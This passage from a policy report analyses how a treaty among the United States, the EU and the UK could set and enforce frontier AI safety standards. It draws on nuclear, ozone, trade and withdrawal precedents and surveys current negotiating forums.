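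### Peer review and the failed amendment of 2015

Notifying governments of accidents does little to prevent them, so in 1994 governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land and sets broad duties, such as having an independent regulator and checking a plant's safety throughout its life. The United States, Britain and Euratom (the EU's sister organisation for nuclear energy) are parties to both conventions.

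The safety convention has no inspectors and no penalties. Every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets its duties, the other parties send written questions, and its officials defend the report before a group of their peers. The discussions are confidential, which helps officials speak frankly but makes it harder to put public pressure on governments. A government that wants to hide a weakness can leave it out of its report, and a few parties have failed to file one.

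After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding rule that nuclear plants be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land for years. Governments would also have to apply this aim when improving existing plants. In April 2014 the parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference. The EU supported it and adopted a similar rule for its own member states that July.

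The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. American officials argued that ratification would take years, because three quarters of the parties had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect, and that it would leave the parties with different obligations, because the amendment would bind only those that had ratified it. Critics suspected that the cost of refitting old reactors was a bigger reason for the opposition. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and could not reach consensus on the amendment. The parties instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which includes much of the Swiss aim as principles without legal force, and agreed to report on those principles in their regular reviews.

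This is uncomfortably close to the situation with frontier AI. The EU had a strict rule at home and wanted others to accept it, while the United States preferred a statement of principles. The episode suggests that the parties should put any duty that must be binding in the original text, because a later amendment gives reluctant governments another chance to refuse. The reporting procedure remained useful after the amendment failed because it let governments ask one another about a rule that none of them could enforce.

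### What has to be checked, and by whom

Peer review would be too weak alone for frontier AI, because a government report cannot show whether a company's safeguards work. Somebody has to look at four different things:

| What to check | Who should check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | The developer's home authority | Compare the safety framework with the agreed contents and with internal records |
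| Test results | The three testing bodies | Repeat a sample and read the full records |
| Safeguards in use | Outside evaluators, and any testing body for a released model | Probe the model on sale; examine access controls and monitoring inside the company |
| Enforcement by a government | The other two parties | Review its reports, staff and cases, and ask questions |

Documents take the least effort to check, but they are also the easiest thing for a company to write well without doing the work they describe. Checking safeguards takes more effort. UK AISI can open an ordinary account and test whether a released model will help with a cyberattack, but it cannot see from outside how a company controls its unreleased agents. To check those controls, an evaluator needs to talk to staff and read logs.

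*Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A treaty among allies could start near the lowest level and require a higher one if a company's answers were inconsistent.

The evaluators' independence is another problem, because under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor. A New York proposal would require audits by independent, state-licensed firms, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A fellow of the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which already work with American security agencies and do not depend on developers' money. Either would be an improvement, though the research centres would have to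 earn the trust of the UK and the EU as well as the United States.

Checking a government's compliance is the most delicate job, but incident reports can help. Suppose that developers in one country report 20 incidents in a year, while users, victims and employees separately report 15, of which ten are also on the developers' list. The developers reported two thirds of the incidents that outsiders noticed. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 30, of which the authority would know of 25. This estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists. Still, if the developers' share was two thirds in Europe and one fifth in the United States, the US government would have to explain the difference.

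Both state laws let the public report incidents and require annual anonymised summaries, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. These summaries could supply some of the numbers. A review should also cover whether anyone is employed to enforce the rules. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

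### Why allies need less intrusive checks

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a scientific finding. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

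If rivals agreed to limit computation, each side would have to convince the other that it had no secret data centre, and a side that cheated undetected might gain a decisive military advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement that shows how much checking this would take. Its coalition, led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval for training above 10²² FLOP.

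To enforce those limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and give inspectors continuing physical access. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Even 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, if each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

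Checking compliance with a safety-standards treaty among the United States, the EU and the UK would require much less searching for hidden activity. The companies are known, they sell their models openly, and each party can test those models. All three parties have courts and a free press, and company employees can complain. If an American company skipped a test, Europeans would face a more dangerous product rather than a hidden weapon, and they could still restrict that product in their own market. The argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally. It would fail altogether if the treaty also capped computation or the speed of AI-driven research, because an undetected violation could then be very valuable to the violator.

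*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield and two colleagues, proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would require audits of developers' models, information security and governance above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

Like Scher and colleagues, Martin and Kelly (2026) address the United States and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both rivals. The second part of their model relies on reporting and independent audits to check compliance.

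The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the most suitable audits for the three allies, since they cover much of what the parties would need to know without putting inspectors beside the chips. Its power to pause is a poor fit because foreign institutes could stop an American company's work, while UK AISI cannot now stop a company even in Britain. The interviews and whistleblower protections that Scher and colleagues propose would be worth copying because they are cheap and can reveal things that documents do not.

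Since 1997, the chemical weapons treaty has let a party demand a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation, but no party is known to have demanded one. Governments may find a formal accusation against another state too hostile. An AI agreement could include a milder version. If Britain doubted an American developer's account, it could ask the American authority to visit the developer and take a British observer along. A routine right to send observers would probably get more use than challenge inspections.

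In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear experience to warn against designing verification around the worst case. Panda also recommends doing the technical work before a political opportunity appears, and proposes an exchange among verification experts. The three testing bodies could start such an exchange now, without a treaty.

### Classified results

Some of the most worrying findings will be secret. Tech Policy Press suggests that the US government keep its attack tests classified but publish a computing or capability screen, so that developers know whether they are under review. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends consulting the intelligence agencies on every evaluation and making as much of each evaluation public as is practical.

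These ideas help developers and the public more than they help a treaty partner, who needs to know what the secret test found. The home authority could write an unclassified conclusion, such as "the model gives serious help with attacks on power grids", without revealing how officials know. Intelligence services already prepare reports this way for readers with lower clearance. The partner would have to take the conclusion on trust, so the treaty could also let one cleared expert from each party read the full results in the host's building.

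The EU has had an agreement with the United States on protecting classified information since 2007 and a similar one with Britain since 2021. These agreements allow the parties to share such information safely but do not require them to share it.

### Trade secrets

California's law lets a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can and keeps the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A treaty could adopt these sensible protections, but California may share the reports only with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, not with foreign authorities. New York's office has more freedom to share reports with other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan,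 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel among the states.

Reports would therefore have to reach Europe through the US government. Federal officials can commit a crime by disclosing trade secrets without legal authority, so Congress would need to grant that authority when it approved the treaty. The AI Act already lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that protects it, and the treaty could serve as that agreement. Companies would be more willing to cooperate if the treaty also kept the reports from trade negotiators and required a record of everyone who read them.

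### Europe's missing intelligence service

The EU's intelligence centre mainly analyses what national services choose to send and has no spies of its own. The AI Office therefore has no natural counterpart to offer the American and British agencies that study AI-assisted attacks, and they may hesitate to share secret material with it.

The treaty could let a few AI Office staff with national security clearance receive warnings directly. Alternatively, the EU could choose one or two national services to receive the secret material and advise the AI Office. The United States would probably prefer the second arrangement, though other member states might resent France or Germany knowing more than they did.

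Neither settles what the Commission could do with a secret warning. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld a lower EU court's decision to annul sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the EU authorities had not produced evidence to support the allegations against him. A developer ordered to withdraw a model on secret evidence could make a similar complaint. The AI Office would do better to use secret intelligence to decide what to test, then base any order on its own test results, which it could show to the company and a judge.

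## Penalties, trade measures and withdrawal

An order to withdraw a model works only if the developer is penalized for ignoring it. If Northlight, an American company, skipped a required test and the US government fined it, the company would have broken the law, but the United States would have complied with the treaty. The United States would breach the treaty if it never passed the law or never enforced it. Domestic regulators and courts can penalize the company, but only the other two parties can put pressure on the government.

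### What a company can lose

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the AI Act, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a request to restrict or recall a model. Suppose Northlight has annual revenue of $40 billion:

| Jurisdiction | Largest fine | For Northlight |
|---|---|---|
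| European Union | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal government | None for breaking the White House accord | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | Nothing |

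The EU's maximum fine for Northlight is $1.2 billion, which the company earns in about 11 days. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Northlight earns in about 13 minutes. California could fine it for several violations at once, but would need 1,200 of them to match the EU's maximum. General law fills some gaps. For instance, the FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers about safety, though it usually has to obtain an order first and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order.

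The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 but does not appear to have announced any fines. Four months is too short to conclude much from this. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, had applied to those companies for 13 months before the Commission issued its first fines. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act.

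The treaty could let each party set its own maximum fine, as long as it is at least 1% of worldwide turnover, which would be $400 million for Northlight. It could also require each party to take account of fines that a company had already paid elsewhere for the same failure. Without that rule, three authorities with the EU's powers could together fine it 9% of a year's turnover for one skipped test.

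Fines may still fail to deter a company that believes it is a few months from an overwhelming lead. An order to stop is harder to treat as a business expense. In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive made Anthropic switch off two models within hours, without a fine.

### What a government can lose

A government that breaks a treaty usually faces consultations first. If talks fail, many treaties let the other side take the dispute to arbitrators. If the government ignores their ruling, its partners may withhold some of the benefits they promised it. If a treaty has no such procedure, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. It lets parties suspend or end a treaty after a "material" breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of something essential to its purpose.

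It can be hard to prove that a government has failed to enforce its own law. In 2010 the United States complained that Guatemala was breaching their trade agreement by not enforcing its labour laws. In 2017 the arbitrators found that Guatemala had failed to protect workers at several sites, but the United States lost because it had not shown a sustained or recurring failure that affected trade. An AI treaty should therefore require each party to enforce its law, without making the complaining party prove any effect on trade.

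Governments seldom take disputes with allies this far. A case takes years and damages relations that the government needs for other purposes, and the winner's argument may later be used against it. The United States and the EU sued each other at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004 over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus. Both won and imposed tariffs, and they agreed a truce in 2021. A weaker country may win and gain little. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American limits on online gambling, and in 2007 the WTO allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights. Antigua was still asking for a settlement more than a decade later.

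A government that loses a case can also withdraw from the court's jurisdiction. In March 2005, after Mexico won its case over the consular rights of prisoners such as José Medellín, the United States withdrew from the protocol that had let Mexico sue.

Under an AI treaty, the EU and the UK could penalize the United States by refusing to accept CAISI's test results, which would send American developers back to separate testing. In the example of Kestrel, this would add 20 weeks of engineers' work for Northlight, which is trivial for a company of its size and far less than the penalty that kept both sides strict in the simple game. The United States could do far more damage by suspending its promise of access to models, since European hospitals and security agencies might depend on them.

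The drafters could reduce this imbalance by letting a party stop recognising another's tests at once, but suspend access only after arbitrators had ruled in its favour. They should also state that a party may keep an untested model out of its own market without breaching the treaty. Exclusion from the European market is the only penalty available to the allies that a large American developer would really fear.

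### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer shows what trade penalties can do in good conditions. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to specific cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

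The Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption, so it could not take effect while the largest users stayed out. The Senate approved it 83 to 0, and it entered into force in January 1989.

The parties soon found that halving was not enough. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate CFCs in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. For chemicals the Protocol already covers, they can make such an "adjustment" by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, though in practice they have done so by consensus. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice and without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

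Majority voting would work badly in a three-party treaty, but the distinction between adjustments and amendments is worth copying. Making an agreed cyberattack test harder would resemble an adjustment, while adding a duty to test for a new kind of risk would resemble an amendment.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made staying outside it expensive. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. They later banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties, and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-parties could be exempted from these bans if they showed that they met the same limits. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics with circuit boards cleaned in CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, partly because customs officers could not tell which goods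 were affected.

Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 198 ratifying parties to the 1985 Vienna Convention. Trade limits partly explain this, but developing countries also had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, both after the fund was created. It is difficult to separate the effect of the threatened trade limits from that of the fund.

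Under the Montreal Protocol, a government that cannot comply is supposed to report itself to a committee of ten parties. In 1995 Russia and several neighbours announced that they would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. Other governments limited Russia's exports of ozone-depleting chemicals but helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. This probably worked better than a lawsuit would have.

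Only some of the conditions behind this success exist for frontier AI:

| Condition | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs | A handful of companies train the leading models |
| Substitutes | Chemical companies could sell replacements | Safeguards reduce a model's dangers, but no harmless product replaces its abilities |
| Measurement | Tonnes of a named chemical | Test results that depend on the method |
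| Border checks | Customs officers can inspect cylinders and refrigerators | Users can download a model or reach it online |
| American interest | Officials put the benefits far above the costs | Officials disagree about the risks and fear losing to China |

The last row may matter most. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country roughly $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained from strict rules even if others had cheated, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It used trade limits to bring in the rest of the world. On frontier AI, by contrast, the United States is the party that most needs persuading.

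### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and eleven colleagues (2023), proposes a similar use of trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI and certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions, and a country might have to apply both bans to be certified itself.

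Aviation already has a similar arrangement. The American regulator, the FAA, judges whether other governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until September 2023. This gave the airlines a strong reason to press their government to hire more inspectors, even though they had not necessarily done anything wrong themselves.

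The proposal lets the three parties rely on a small organisation, which can check a few dozen governments more easily than thousands of products, and lets each government keep control of its own companies. It also gives other governments a reason to join.

The import ban is the weak part because engineers, designers and accountants now use AI for so much ordinary work that almost any product could count as embodying it. A customs officer cannot tell whether a shoe's designer used a model from an uncertified country. The same difficulty defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs. A workable ban would cover the models themselves and perhaps devices that contain them.

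The scheme would also work much better against a small country than a large one. If the United States failed to enforce its rules, the organisation would have to withdraw the American certificate. The other members could then either cut themselves off from American models or ignore their own rule. For the three allies, certification would be more useful as a condition of entry for new members than as a way to discipline the United States.

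### What trade law would allow

All three parties belong to the WTO, and a treaty among them would not release them from their duties to its other members, including China. Which WTO rules apply depends on whether a model is supplied as a good or as a service. A robot with a model inside is a good, while access to a model over the internet is probably a service. The law on downloaded software is less settled.

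The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods, lets governments set safety requirements provided they do not treat imports worse than similar products made domestically or in other countries, or restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires. Legitimate aims include safety and national security. A rule that every covered model must pass the same test, wherever its developer is based, would have a good chance of meeting these conditions.

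A ban on everything from an uncertified country is much harder to defend. WTO rules generally forbid import bans and discrimination between members, so a government imposing such a ban would need an exception, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. Even then, it could not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions.

A dispute over shrimp shows how judges might apply this. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban but ruled against how the government had applied it. Officials had in effect required other countries to copy the American programme, and had negotiated seriously with some governments but not others. The United States then accepted programmes that were comparably effective and tried to negotiate with the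 countries that had complained. The Appellate Body upheld the revised system in 2001.

An AI certification scheme could follow the same pattern by accepting different laws that work equally well and offering talks to every affected government. It could also let a developer in an uncertified country submit its own model for testing, much as the ozone treaty let a non-party prove that it met the limits. No WTO member has brought a case against the ozone treaty's trade rules.

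The General Agreement on Trade in Services has similar exceptions, and many of its duties apply only to the sectors a country has agreed to open. But if the three recognised one another's tests of online models, they would have to give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join the arrangement. China could ask for such talks, though the three would not have to accept tests they considered unreliable.

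A government could also invoke the national security exception, which covers action it "considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. A panel decided in 2019 that judges may check whether those circumstances exist, a view the United States rejects.

The WTO has become less able to enforce its rules. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block a final ruling by appealing. The EU, the UK and China have joined a substitute arrangement for appeals among its members. China could therefore get a final ruling against a European ban on its models, but probably not against an identical American one.

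### The dispute over European digital rules

American complaints about European technology law mostly concern the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act (which covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms) and national taxes on digital services, rather than frontier AI. But the dispute has become so bitter that an AI treaty could hardly avoid it.

In August 2025, days after the US and the EU published their trade framework, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes and rules, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. That November, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered to lower steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU loosened its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, a vice president of the Commission, replied that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation", Bloomberg's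 *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reports.

In December 2025 the EU fined the social network X €120 million. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the trade deal had promised American digital companies fair treatment (Bloomberg, *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*, 2025). His office warned that US law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services, and it named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market. The list, reported in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, included Mistral AI, the most prominent European developer of general-purpose models.

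Relations seemed to improve in the spring. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, quotes Greer as confirming in April that the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever", and sets out the case for retaliation if the talks failed. Euronews (2026) reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, was willing to hold a "digital dialogue" but could offer nothing that affected legislation. In June the European Parliament approved the trade deal by 440 votes to 151, but this left the argument over digital rules unresolved (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). The same month, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff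 For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services. The next day Trump promised an immediate investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. He also predicted that the EU's penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Section 301 had become more important because the Supreme Court had struck down his broadest tariffs (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*).

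Greer's office does not appear to have formally opened the promised investigation. In November it completed a separate one into excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies (USTR, 2026). It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and invited comments until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). That case does not concern digital rules, but the tariff would give Washington something to bargain with. In October the United States had again linked lower steel tariffs to softer enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026).

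Neither the United States nor the EU is retreating. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), relaying POLITICO, reports that EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax. On 1 December, with American duties on steel and aluminium reaching 50%, Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) discussed whether the EU would retaliate.

A treaty could take frontier safety out of this dispute. If the United States had agreed to the tests and enforced them itself, a European fine for skipping one would be hard to describe as an attack on American companies. The parties could promise not to impose tariffs in response to good-faith enforcement of the agreed duties. Congress could support that promise by excluding such enforcement from Section 301, since otherwise domestic law would still let a president ignore it.

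The treaty could also worsen disputes between the United States and the EU over technology rules. Even if Brussels treated all companies alike, most of those it fined would be American. American negotiators might demand a weaker Digital Markets Act in return for signing. If the EU agreed, the treaty would lose support in the European Parliament, and if it refused, the safety talks could fail over competition rules.

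There is some common ground. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* describes a visit to Paris and Brussels in December 2025 by three American state legislators from both parties. It recommends starting a dialogue with narrow subjects, including malicious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A treaty limited to severe risks would fit that approach. Negotiators would do best to leave taxes, content and competition out of the text.

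### Who can take a party out

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. In December 1978 President Carter gave Taiwan the year's notice required to end its defence treaty with the United States. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that the president needed their consent. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of the case without deciding who was right. Four justices considered the dispute a political question that courts should not answer, and a fifth thought the case premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president.

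Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. Trump left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined it, and left again in January 2026. That month, Trump also ordered the country to leave 66 bodies, including the UN's framework climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

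Congress can try to prevent a president from withdrawing from a treaty. A December 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress, but nobody has tested it in court. Congress had also required 120 days' warning before the government gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, and the administration disregarded the requirement as unconstitutional. A similar clause in an AI statute would make withdrawal politically harder, but the allies could not rely on it.

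In Britain, ministers can normally leave a treaty without a vote, just as they can join one. The Supreme Court made an exception for leaving the EU in 2017, because it would remove rights that Parliament had put into domestic law. For the EU to leave a treaty, the Council must decide to do so, and the European Parliament must probably consent. EU courts can also undo an arrangement that no government wants to end, as the Schrems cases showed.

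### How much notice

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a party cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Most important treaties have such a clause:

| Treaty | Notice | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea, though many states reject its withdrawal |
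| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | United States |
| Paris Agreement | One year, after an initial three | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | One year, after an initial four | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | Two years | Japan |

Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that would cap training compute among the NATO countries and China. He considers a case in which a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the outside country began building could be free of the cap by the time that country was ready to train. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that two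 political scientists studied, so most require longer notice.

Under Finke's plan, a party could withdraw only because of extraordinary events. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. The cap would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it safely. The parties could then agree on those conditions, extend the cap by two years or end it.

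The argument for a short notice period is much weaker for a treaty on safety standards. A member of Finke's agreement cannot train a larger model until it withdraws, but a developer under common testing rules can keep training throughout the notice period. The remaining partners would need time to replace the tests and warnings the departing party had provided. A year's notice would give UK AISI and the AI Office a better chance to hire testers and negotiate access with developers directly.

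The length of the notice period could decide whether a new president's first impulse to withdraw takes effect. If a president who took office on 20 January 2029 gave notice that day, a four-month period would end the American commitment on 20 May, before Congress had done much about it. A one-year period would last until January 2030, leaving time for hearings, lobbying by companies and a change of mind. The objection to a longer period is that governments sign more readily when they can leave easily. The drafters could answer it by letting a party quickly suspend a single burdensome duty in an emergency, while requiring a year's notice to leave the treaty.

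Some duties should continue after a party withdraws. A government that has received another country's secret test results, for example, must still keep them secret. The Energy Charter Treaty goes much further, with a clause that protects existing energy investments for 20 years after a country leaves. The EU and the UK both left in 2025, and the clause still applies to them.

### Laws that outlast a treaty

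When a government leaves a treaty, the laws it passed to implement the treaty normally remain in force until the legislature repeals them. Britain left the EU in January 2020 but kept thousands of EU rules, including those on data protection, because Parliament had made them part of British law.

A country that writes treaty duties into its own law can keep them in force even if it leaves the treaty. The United States did this for HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to cut their production and import by 85% by 2036, and in September 2022 the Senate approved the matching amendment to the Montreal Protocol by 69 votes to 27. If a president left the Protocol, American companies would still have to make the cuts. Passing the law first probably also helped with ratification, because senators were voting on duties already in American law.

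Congress could do the same for frontier AI by putting the duties to test models and report incidents directly into a statute. It would have to avoid wording such as "while the agreement is in force", which would let a president end the duties by leaving the treaty. A president could still enforce the statute weakly or cut CAISI's staff, and leaving the treaty would still end the recognition of tests, which depends on other governments.

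Preemption could give the companies with the most influence in Washington a commercial reason to ask the president to stay in the treaty. The statute could displace California's and New York's conflicting rules only while the United States remained a party. If the president then gave notice of withdrawal, developers would face separate state laws again in a year, as well as separate tests in London and Brussels.

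## Where an agreement could be negotiated

The United States, the EU and the UK already discuss frontier AI in several forums, but none appears to have a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on it.

| Forum | Who takes part | Text so far | Could the result bind governments? | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | Nineteen countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union | Carolina Principles, September 2026; Manchester Compact proposed | Only if members negotiated a separate treaty | Miami, 14–15 December 2026; Manchester, 27–28 November 2027 |
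| G7 | The US, the UK, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, plus the EU | Voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, 2023 | Only if members negotiated a separate treaty | Summit in the United States, 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | First report of the UN's scientific panel, July 2026 | Only if members opened treaty talks and ratified the result | New York, May 2027 |
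| Council of Europe | Its 46 members, the EU and invited states such as the US | Framework Convention, 2024 | Yes, through a protocol | First meeting of the parties, once the treaty is in force |

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 after leaders meet this month at President Trump's golf resort near Miami. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) gives the dates of that meeting, and *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the dates of the 2027 summit in Manchester. The two summits are just over 11 months apart.

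Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree the Manchester Compact there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
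4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Negotiators could turn incident reporting and independent checks into treaty duties fairly easily, by adding deadlines and rights of access. Human control would be harder to make a treaty duty. A government can require developers to test for loss of control, but it cannot promise that they will keep control when UK AISI itself doubts that today's techniques will be adequate for much stronger models.

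None of the four yet includes a specific test, threshold or deadline. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and that paper may matter more than the wording of the Compact. If it specifies tests, the number of attempts and the access testers need, it could become the first draft of a technical annex. If it only expands on the guardrails, Britain will start its presidency without a text negotiators can edit.

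Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a POLITICO analysis, reports that Britain will first have to win consensus on technical standards for advanced AI. The obstacles it lists are American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements inside the British government. Burnham hopes to repeat the success of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who rallied rich countries behind tighter financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

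Brown's example is less encouraging for anyone who wants binding rules. The G20 left the details of bank capital rules to the Basel Committee, and the United States has still not enacted the last of the committee's standards. Even if Burnham matched Brown's achievement, each government might still be free to ignore what was agreed.

In the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control over AI but needs the support of both the United States and China. That is right for a global compact, but a treaty among the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom would not need China, though Washington's willingness to join may depend on what China does.

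### What the G20 agreed in September

Britain also has to work with a text that is unfavourable to binding standards. On 2 September 2026, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, G20 ministers adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). Under these principles, governments should apply existing sector rules where appropriate and write new ones only to fill gaps. They should also consider what is lost by delaying a technology, and promote "voluntary international cooperation". In the accompanying statement (G20, 2026), ministers ask members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing international discussions.

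The G20 principles are not binding. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every G20 member endorsed them, including China and Russia, and that leaders will consider formally adopting them in Miami. Burnham may therefore endorse them this month and then seek a stronger agreement from the same governments for most of a year.

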